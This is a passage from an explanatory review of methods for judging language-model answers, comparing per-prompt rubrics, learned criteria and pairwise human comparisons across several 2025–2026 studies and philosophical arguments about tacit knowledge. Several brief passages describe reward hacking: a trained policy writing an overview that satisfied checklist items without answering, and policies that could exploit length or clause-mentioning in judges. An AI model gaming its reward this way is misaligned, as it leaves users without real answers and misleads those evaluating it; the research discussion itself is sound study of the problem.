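A few principles for a whole dataset have the same weakness as the generic rubric. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate rubric for each prompt. A language model reads the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, then writes two kinds of criteria. Hard rules cover what the prompt explicitly asks for, such as a word limit, and principles cover general qualities such as sound reasoning. The model then judges the same pair using the rubric, and the team keeps the rubric only if the verdict matches the original choice. They use the remaining rubrics to train one model to write rubrics from the prompt alone and another to judge answers with them.

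The pair of 8-billion-parameter models averaged 70.1 percent across ten tests, compared with 61.7 percent for the best rival of similar size. The same language model averaged 57.7 percent when it wrote and applied rubrics without this training, so contrasting good and bad answers seems to teach a model to write useful criteria. However, for the science and medical questions, two existing reward models, rather than people, picked the best and worst answers, so a rubric recovered from those pairs describes a reward model's preferences.

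The filter can also pass a rubric that had no effect on the verdict. With only two answers to compare, a judge that guesses will match the recorded choice half the time, whatever the rubric contains, and a judge that would have picked the right answer without the rubric will match it more often.

Many criteria in these rubrics appear unnecessary. When Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, deleted some of them at random and retrained the judge, its accuracy never fell by more than 0.42 points. Their own method first analyzes each answer separately, and every observation must quote the text that supports it. A large language model then compares the two analyses and writes a short rubric covering only the differences that would explain the choice. The rubrics then go through the same kind of filter.

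An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples. With these rubrics, a judge that had received no extra training scored 86.1 percent on RM-Bench and 81.1 percent on the hard pairs. Training the judge as well left its RM-Bench score almost unchanged, at 85.8 percent. But unlike the rubric writer in *OpenRubrics*, which reads only the prompt, this one reads both answers first, so it can tailor the criteria to the answer it already prefers.

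### When a rubric makes the judge worse

In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) measured whether a rubric changes a reward model's verdict. They trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models to reason before judging, then gave them rubrics written by the language models they were built from. With the rubrics, the average score across four benchmarks fell from 55.0 to 52.8 percent for the weaker model, based on Tulu 3, and rose slightly, from 74.7 to 75.6 percent, for the stronger one, based on Qwen3.

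These averages hide large effects in both directions. GPT-5 graded several rubrics for each of 300 hard pairs. The Qwen3 reward model got 61.0 percent of the pairs right without a rubric, 74.7 percent with a highly graded one and 49.3 percent with a poorly graded one. GPT-5 was told which answer was supposed to win, so some rubrics may have earned high grades mainly by pointing to that answer. But the drop from 61.0 to 49.3 percent means that bad criteria led the model to misjudge pairs it had gotten right without a rubric.

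To deal with this, C2 compares the judge's confidence with and without each rubric:

margin = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

A rubric counts as helpful if its margin is above both zero and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if its margin is below both. Suppose that without a rubric, the judge gives the tilt explanation a 60 percent chance of being better, which is a margin of 0.41. A rubric about scientific accuracy that raises the chance to 80 percent has a margin of 1.39 and is helpful. One about warmth and vividness that lowers it to 30 percent has a margin of −0.85 and is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 55 percent is neither, because it reduces the margin but the judge still picks the right answer.

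For each pair, Kawabata and Sugawara generated 16 rubrics and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They trained one model to write rubrics like the helpful ones, and trained the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. If the judge labels a rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without a rubric. The whole method needed only the recorded choices.

| Average across four benchmarks | Tulu 3 | Qwen3 |
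|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| With its own rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| With rubrics from a model four times larger | 70.4% | 78.4% |

Training Qwen3 not to rely on bad rubrics helped it as much as giving it better ones from a larger model. Tulu 3 gained far more from the larger model's rubrics, so C2 can't fully make up for a weak model's missing knowledge. Leaving misleading rubrics out of the training reduced both models' accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. C2 uses about 2.5 times as much computation as the judge alone, but it still led by two to three points when the judge was given the same amount of computation and its answers were combined by voting.

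### Learning the weights from comparisons

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, think that self-written rubrics fail because they describe good answers in general. Almost any decent answer is clear and complete, so these criteria don't separate two decent answers. Their method asks a language model what tells the chosen answer apart from the rejected one, and collects the results in a bank of about 1,000 criteria that all prompts share. For a new prompt, a small network selects six criteria, and the judge's lead for one answer is

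lead = sum of (relevance to the prompt × weight × verdict)

The verdict for each criterion runs from −1.25 to 1.25. An answer gets 1 if it alone passes, plus 0.25 if the judge also rates it better on that criterion. Suppose the criterion "gives the correct cause" has a relevance of 0.6 and a weight of 2, and "uses a familiar example" has a relevance of 0.4 and a weight of 0.5. If the tilt explanation earns the full 1.25 on the first and the campfire explanation earns it on the second, the tilt explanation leads by 0.6 × 2 × 1.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 1.25 = 1.25.

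The method fits the relevances and weights to 36,591 comparisons in HelpSteer3 by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + e^−lead). It is an ordinary reward model, except that it uses a weighted checklist that a person can read in place of the network's hidden state. After each round of fitting, the researchers look for pairs that the checklist gets wrong or barely right. They have a language model write a plausible but worse rival to each preferred answer, then derive new criteria from these difficult cases.

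The method was tested on RubricBench, a set of 1,147 pairs chosen because surface features often mislead judges. The same LLM judge was right 55.2 percent of the time without a rubric, 59.0 percent with rubrics it wrote itself, 82.8 percent with the learned criteria and 83.1 percent with rubrics people wrote for each prompt. Giving the learned criteria equal weights reduced accuracy from 82.8 to 64.3 percent. The importance labels in *Rubrics as Rewards* hardly mattered, perhaps because a language model guessed them, whereas these weights came from thousands of human choices.

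The learned criteria and the human rubrics were about equally accurate, but they gave conflicting verdicts on 26.8 percent of the pairs, so the method had not fully recovered the human rubrics. Each was right in about half of these conflicts. In one, a user wanted a personal statement polished, and the learned criteria favoured a tidy list of suggestions over the polished statement because, unlike the human rubric, none of them checked whether the answer had done the task. The learned criteria were also clearly worse on safety, at 83.8 percent against 92.5. On three general benchmarks, they barely changed the judge's score, which was 87.2 percent with them and 87.0 without any rubric.

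### Why a recovered rule may not be the annotators' reason

All of these methods keep a rule because it predicts choices. Findeis and colleagues point out that the annotators may never have used the rule, and that several lists of principles can explain the same data equally well. In the example of 100 explanations where the longer one won 95 times and so did the better one, "choose the longer explanation" and "choose the better explanation" would both pass every filter with the same score. Translating a preference into English doesn't solve the identification problem or remove the bias of the judge that tests the rules. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their bank inherits the systematic biases of the single language model that helped to build it.

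A written rule makes a bias easier to notice and correct. A developer who finds "is overly lengthy" in a list of recovered principles can delete it, which is much easier than finding the corresponding direction in a reward model's hidden states. But if the judge itself also favors long answers, it may still score them higher under "thorough" or "complete" after the rule is deleted. Testing the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in length would reveal this.

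Annotators' choices alone are not enough to tell whether a rule was their reason for choosing. Movva and colleagues compared the features they found with some annotators' written explanations, but people don't always know their own reasons. A better test would be to change one feature of an answer and ask the same people to choose again.

Rules can also be recovered from measured results instead of preferences. In *AdaPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), AI agents made five attempts at each of 38 data science competitions, and a language model looked for behaviour that distinguished the attempts near the top of the results from those near the bottom. It condensed 906 observations into 17 criteria, such as comparing a first working solution with at least one stronger type of model. Those criteria, along with two others, then helped agents on harder competitions. Because the attempts were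 compared by score, a habit that merely looked impressive would have had no advantage.

Researchers could do the same with explanations. They would collect many explanations of the seasons, give them to similar pupils, test the pupils a month later, and derive rules from which explanations worked and which didn't. The rules would still be correlations, but with what pupils remembered.

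## Do comparisons or rules capture expert judgement better?

Deriving rules from pupils' test results would take a new experiment for every topic, so most standards of quality will have to come from experts. An expert can supply them by choosing between answers or by writing down what makes an answer good. Philosophers and education researchers have long argued about which method conveys more of the expert's knowledge, and recent experiments have produced conflicting results.

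### What experts know but cannot say

The classic argument for examples is that experts recognise more than they can describe. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, wrote that there are things we "know but cannot tell". A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how she does it, and people recognise a friend's face even though their description of it would fit millions of others. Polanyi thought medical diagnosis works the same way. A student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the knowledge is useless until the student has practised applying it on patients.

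*Tacit Knowledge*, a paper from the London School of Economics, separates two claims that Polanyi often treated as one. The weaker claim is that experts can follow rules without being able to state them, and the stronger is that nobody could ever state them. Only the stronger claim would make writing rubrics hopeless, and Polanyi accepted that studies of movement can identify some parts of a physical skill. Reward models complicate the question because one that learned to judge exactly as an expert does would contain the whole standard in its weights, but as billions of numbers that nobody could read as rules.

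D. Royce Sadler (not the Sadler who helped to make *A Private Universe*) made a similar case about university marking in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009). Markers often find an essay brilliant although it isn't outstanding on every criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. Many then quietly adjust the criterion scores until the total matches the grade they think the essay deserves. Sometimes an essay has a very important quality that isn't among the criteria, and the marker only realises this while reading.

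Sadler gives several reasons for the mismatch:

- Published lists for written work usually contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50.
- Adding up scores lets strengths make up for any weakness, so an essay that barely addresses the question still earns points for presentation.
- A sum ignores how qualities combine, and even six criteria form 15 pairs.

He also proposes a strict test for any list of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding piece that falls short on one of them, or a poor piece that does well on all of them. The four-criterion rubric for explaining the seasons fails this test, because a single incomplete sentence got full marks.

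Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so we can't tell from it how often these problems occur. He also admits that overall impressions have well-known faults. For example, markers get tired and let their opinion of a student affect the grade.

### What rules make possible

The best reason to write a standard down is that other people can read it. Students can find out what a marker wants before they write. Someone who thinks a criterion is wrong can point to it, and an auditor can see which criteria an answer failed. A developer can also change a rule without collecting new data. Adding the missing criterion about direct sunlight to the seasons rubric took one line, whereas teaching a reward model the same thing might require annotators to judge hundreds of new pairs.

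A preference dataset contains no written rules that someone could dispute. If annotators chose the campfire explanation because it was friendly, someone has to analyse their choices to find that out.

### Why neither examples nor rules are enough

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke drew a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with a sum. Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All of the person's earlier sums fit both meanings. The person might reply that they learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can reinterpret the words of that rule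 in the same way.

Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what anyone means by a word, a conclusion Kripke called "insane and intolerable". Reward models raise only a milder, practical version of the problem. A finite set of choices fits many standards. For example, if the longer explanation wins as often as the better one, the choices fit both a preference for length and a preference for quality. A written rule also needs interpreting. A judge who applies "uses only words a ten-year-old knows" has to decide whether "axis" is such a word, and a more detailed rule would contain more words to interpret.

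Polanyi likewise argued that teaching by example leaves a gap that the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort. People bridge it because they find some interpretations natural and would never think of others, such as quus. A language model's tendency to favor some interpretations comes largely from pretraining, whether it is learning from comparisons or applying a rubric. We therefore can't determine from philosophy which method will work better for a given model and task.

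### Comparisons in schools

Education researchers have studied both methods for much longer than AI developers have. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research before presenting its own experiment. It cites Pollitt (2012) and a meta-analysis by Verhavert and colleagues (2019) as evidence that comparing essays is more reliable than marking them with rubrics. It also cites studies which found that comparing is less mentally demanding and that novices can do it about as reliably as experienced markers.

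But rubrics can also produce high agreement between markers, and agreement doesn't prove that the markers are right, since they may all be responding to neat presentation or length. Some of the reliability of comparisons may come from pooling many judges' opinions, as the Cambridge Assessment article argued.

A fair test of comparisons against rubrics needs a standard that comes from neither method, because whichever one defines quality, the other can at best match it. In mathematics, researchers have checked comparisons against ordinary exam marks, but essays and legal advice have no such independent measure.

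### Thirty legal tasks judged both ways

Yang and colleagues created such a standard by having a language model write better and worse answers on purpose. They took 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a private collection compiled by the legal AI company Harvey. One task was to revise a clause in a client's favour, and another was to find weaknesses in a motion. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts had reviewed it.

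Claude Opus 4.6 then wrote answers at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompt named the level and applied it to six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, willingness to take a position, and nuance. The team generated 50 versions of each answer at each level, so that no result would depend on one unusually strong or weak version. They deliberately kept the levels close in quality. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 pairs.

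The judges were 51 lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer at each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. Each lawyer alternated between the methods from task to task and never judged the same task both ways. Together they produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
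|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher-quality answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

Comparisons did better on both measures of accuracy, and chance is unlikely to explain either difference. They were also faster. At the median times, ranking three answers takes about 6 minutes by comparison and 14 with a rubric.

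### Why the correlations differ so much more than the win rates

The win rate measures single judgements as the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the higher-quality answer or gave it more points, with equal scores counting as half. Comparisons lead by less than 13 percentage points on this measure.

The rank correlation measures how closely many lawyers' combined judgements match the intended order of the three levels. For each task, Yang and colleagues ranked the levels by their average rubric scores or by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the comparisons. The correlation is 1 if the levels come out in the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbours swap places, and −1 if the order is reversed.

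Combining judgements magnifies a small advantage. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each of them independently has a 67 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93 percent of the time. If each has a 54 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 64 percent of the time. The actual results were similar, though averaging rubric scores isn't quite the same as taking a vote:

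| Order recovered from the combined judgements | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% of tasks | 60% of tasks |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |

More lawyers would probably bring the correlation for comparisons even closer to 1, but they might not improve the rubric scores. If a rubric gives no credit for nuance, adding lawyers who apply it carefully won't change that.

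For someone who wants one lawyer's opinion of two memos, the win rates are the relevant measure, and they show that neither method is very accurate. The correlation is more relevant to a reward model, which also combines thousands of weak judgements. But combining judgements magnifies any error the judges share. If they all preferred longer answers, for example, that preference would survive the averaging as easily as a shared ability to recognise quality.

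### How far the lawyers agreed

A lawyer's choice between two levels matched the majority choice of the other lawyers 66.2 percent of the time, but two lawyers picked at random agreed 55.3 percent of the time. If every lawyer independently chose the higher level 66.9 percent of the time, two of them would agree 55.7 percent of the time, so the lawyers seem to have shared little beyond a modest tendency to prefer the higher level.

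These figures understate how much lawyers would agree about the same two answers, because the lawyers usually saw different versions. Only three comparisons involved the same pair of answers, whereas lawyers scored the same answer with a rubric 206 times, with moderate agreement (0.442). The experiment therefore can't show which method produces more agreement about a particular answer.

The results by experience don't fit Polanyi's argument well. If comparisons draw out knowledge that experts can't put into words, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most from them, but comparisons led by 19 points among lawyers with four to seven years' experience and by only 5 points among those with 20 or more. The seven lawyers in the senior group preferred the higher-quality answer in only 55.7 percent of their comparisons. With so few lawyers, this may be chance, or they may have had a different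 idea of quality from the one in the prompt.

### The results for LLM judges

Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with eight LLM judges, and all of them recovered the intended levels better by comparing answers than by scoring them with a rubric. GPT-5.4 chose the higher-quality answer 59.9 percent of the time when comparing, and gave it the higher score 42.7 percent of the time when using a rubric. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 89.0 and 46.5 percent.

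GPT-5.4's rubric scores were worse than guessing because of the deductions. Its average points for meeting criteria rose with the answers' labelled quality, from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions rose too, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. When the deductions were ignored, the share of tasks in which excellent answers scored above intermediate ones rose from 37 to 83 percent. GPT-5.4 may have deducted points unfairly, or the "excellent" answers may have contained more errors or irrelevant material, which the labels didn't reflect.

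The high score for Opus 4.8 is less impressive than it looks. An earlier Claude model wrote the answers, and the two models may apply similar standards for what counts as "excellent". Always choosing the longer answer would also have beaten Opus 4.8, because the longer answer was the higher-quality one in 99.3 percent of the lawyers' pairs.

### How much of the advantage was length?

The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. To find out how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again, after Claude had rewritten only the weaker answer in each pair to make it longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers' win rate fell from 70.3 to 43.7 percent.

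A simple model splits the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

win rate before = 0.5 + Q + L

win rate after = 0.5 + Q − L

Solving these gives L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070, so about 66 percent of the advantage over guessing was associated with length. This estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 44 to 94 percent, and it depends on the assumption that rewriting the weaker answer changed nothing else that mattered.

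The model estimates that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0 percent of the time if neither answer had the advantage of length. That is close to the 54.2 percent that rubrics achieved on the original answers. Most of the lead could therefore disappear, but we can't say that it would, because the two figures come from different sets of pairs and nobody scored the lengthened answers with rubrics.

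Length isn't necessarily a shortcut here. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and a client might well want them. Lawyers were also no more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference was large: it won 64.0 percent of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7 percent in the quarter with the largest. (These are strictly the win rates of the higher-quality answer, which was nearly always the longer one.)

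### Were the rubrics a fair test of rules?

The rubrics rarely separated better answers from worse ones. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different quality levels on one criterion at a time, roughly three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1 percent of comparisons and fewer in 10.5 percent.

One likely reason is that the rubrics mostly checked coverage. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 items matched one of the six qualities in the prompt, usually completeness. Two memos can both mention a required clause even if only one analyses it well. This supports Sadler's argument that lists leave things out, but it doesn't prove that every list must. A rubric with criteria for depth and nuance might have done much better.

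The artificial quality levels are another limitation. All six qualities rose and fell together, whereas a real memo may be thorough but unclear. In a further test that mixed strong and weak qualities in the same memo, GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons (58 percent against 45), but no lawyers took part. The team also didn't train a model on either kind of judgement, so the results don't show which method would train a better policy.

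### Checklists against reward models in training

Rules have done better in some training experiments. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a language model with 72 billion parameters to write a checklist for each of 130,000 requests that people had made to chatbots. The model first read several answers of varying quality, then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the checklist covered whether the text was in Spanish and whether the translation was accurate and complete.

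The policy, a model with 7 billion parameters, generated two answers to each request. The larger model scored each answer 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the team averaged the scores. A program also checked items that could be verified exactly, such as the presence of a keyword. The team marked the answer with the higher weighted score as preferred and trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization.

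For comparison, the team had two existing reward models choose the preferred answers instead. They also tried the same 72-billion-parameter judge without a checklist. The table shows the policy's scores on five tests, rounded to whole numbers.

| Test | Before training | Skywork-27B | ArmoRM-8B | Judge without checklist | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 77 | 76 | 76 | 75 | 79 |
| InFoBench | 78 | 82 | 84 | 76 | 84 |
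| FollowBench (every constraint met) | 71 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| Arena-Hard | 51 | 55 | 51 | 51 | 55 |
| AlpacaEval | 34 | 45 | 38 | 29 | 36 |

Only the checklists improved the policy on all five tests. The judge's size can't explain this, since the same judge did worse without them. But the paper's title overstates their advantage. Checklists did best or tied for best on the three tests that check whether an answer meets the requirements in a request. The other two, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, measure how often an answer beats one from a version of GPT-4. The Skywork reward model matched checklists on Arena-Hard and was far ahead on AlpacaEval, although correcting for length cut that lead by about half.

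So each method did best on tests that resembled it. Skywork also predicted better which answer people prefer. On RewardBench's harder chat questions, it was right 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 80.7 percent for checklist scores.

As Sadler would have predicted, the checklists were incomplete. In early experiments, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, which apparently satisfied many of the items. To fix this, Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone. This supports both sides of the argument, because the checklists had missed an obvious requirement but needed only one more item to cover it.

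The two reward models had been trained on other people's comparisons for other purposes, and a language model had written the checklists, so this wasn't a test of rules against comparisons from the same experts. Gunjal and colleagues didn't test their rubrics against a reward model trained on preferences, so their results don't answer the question either. The closest test with human comparisons is OpenAI's safety project, where rule-based rewards led to fewer needless refusals and human comparisons led to fewer unsafe answers.

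### Why the studies might disagree

The kind of task probably matters most. Someone who asks for a sentence containing the word "dense" has stated most of what a good answer needs, but a client who asks for advice on a merger hasn't, and part of the lawyer's skill is knowing what to raise. Sadler's argument excludes work whose quality is fully defined by a fixed set of criteria, such as a technical solution judged on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. His view so fits both the success of checklists and the failure of the legal rubrics.

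The two experiments also treated close cases differently. Yang and colleagues chose levels that were hard to tell apart and had the lawyers judge every pair. Viswanathan and colleagues kept only the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one item. A checklist that identifies clear failures can be useful in training even if it would rank two competent memos poorly.

What the writer of the rules has seen may matter more than whether the writer is a person or a model. Harvey's experts wrote their rubrics in 2024, long before Opus 4.6 wrote the answers. Sadler's markers noticed the criteria they had left out when they read actual answers, and the checklists came from looking for failures in actual answers to the same request. With those checklists, the policy's FollowBench score rose from 71.4 to 75.3. When Viswanathan and colleagues wrote checklists from the request alone, it rose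 only to 72.8, and the policy's IFEval score fell slightly. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, rubrics written by people worked about as well as rubrics written by a model with a reference answer. Yang and colleagues doubt that this would hold in law, where experts dispute the reference answers.

Training also demands different things of a judge than evaluation does, because a policy in training can exploit whatever the judge rewards. A policy trained on the lawyers' choices could just write longer memos, and one trained on a legal rubric could learn to mention every required clause without analysing any of them. We can't tell from the lawyers' choices which policy would give better advice.

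The two methods can also be combined. Viswanathan and colleagues used rules to produce comparisons, and Yang and colleagues suggest giving experts a rubric to consult while they compare, without making them add up the points. Sadler's markers already did something similar when they read the criteria, decided on a grade and then adjusted the scores to match it.
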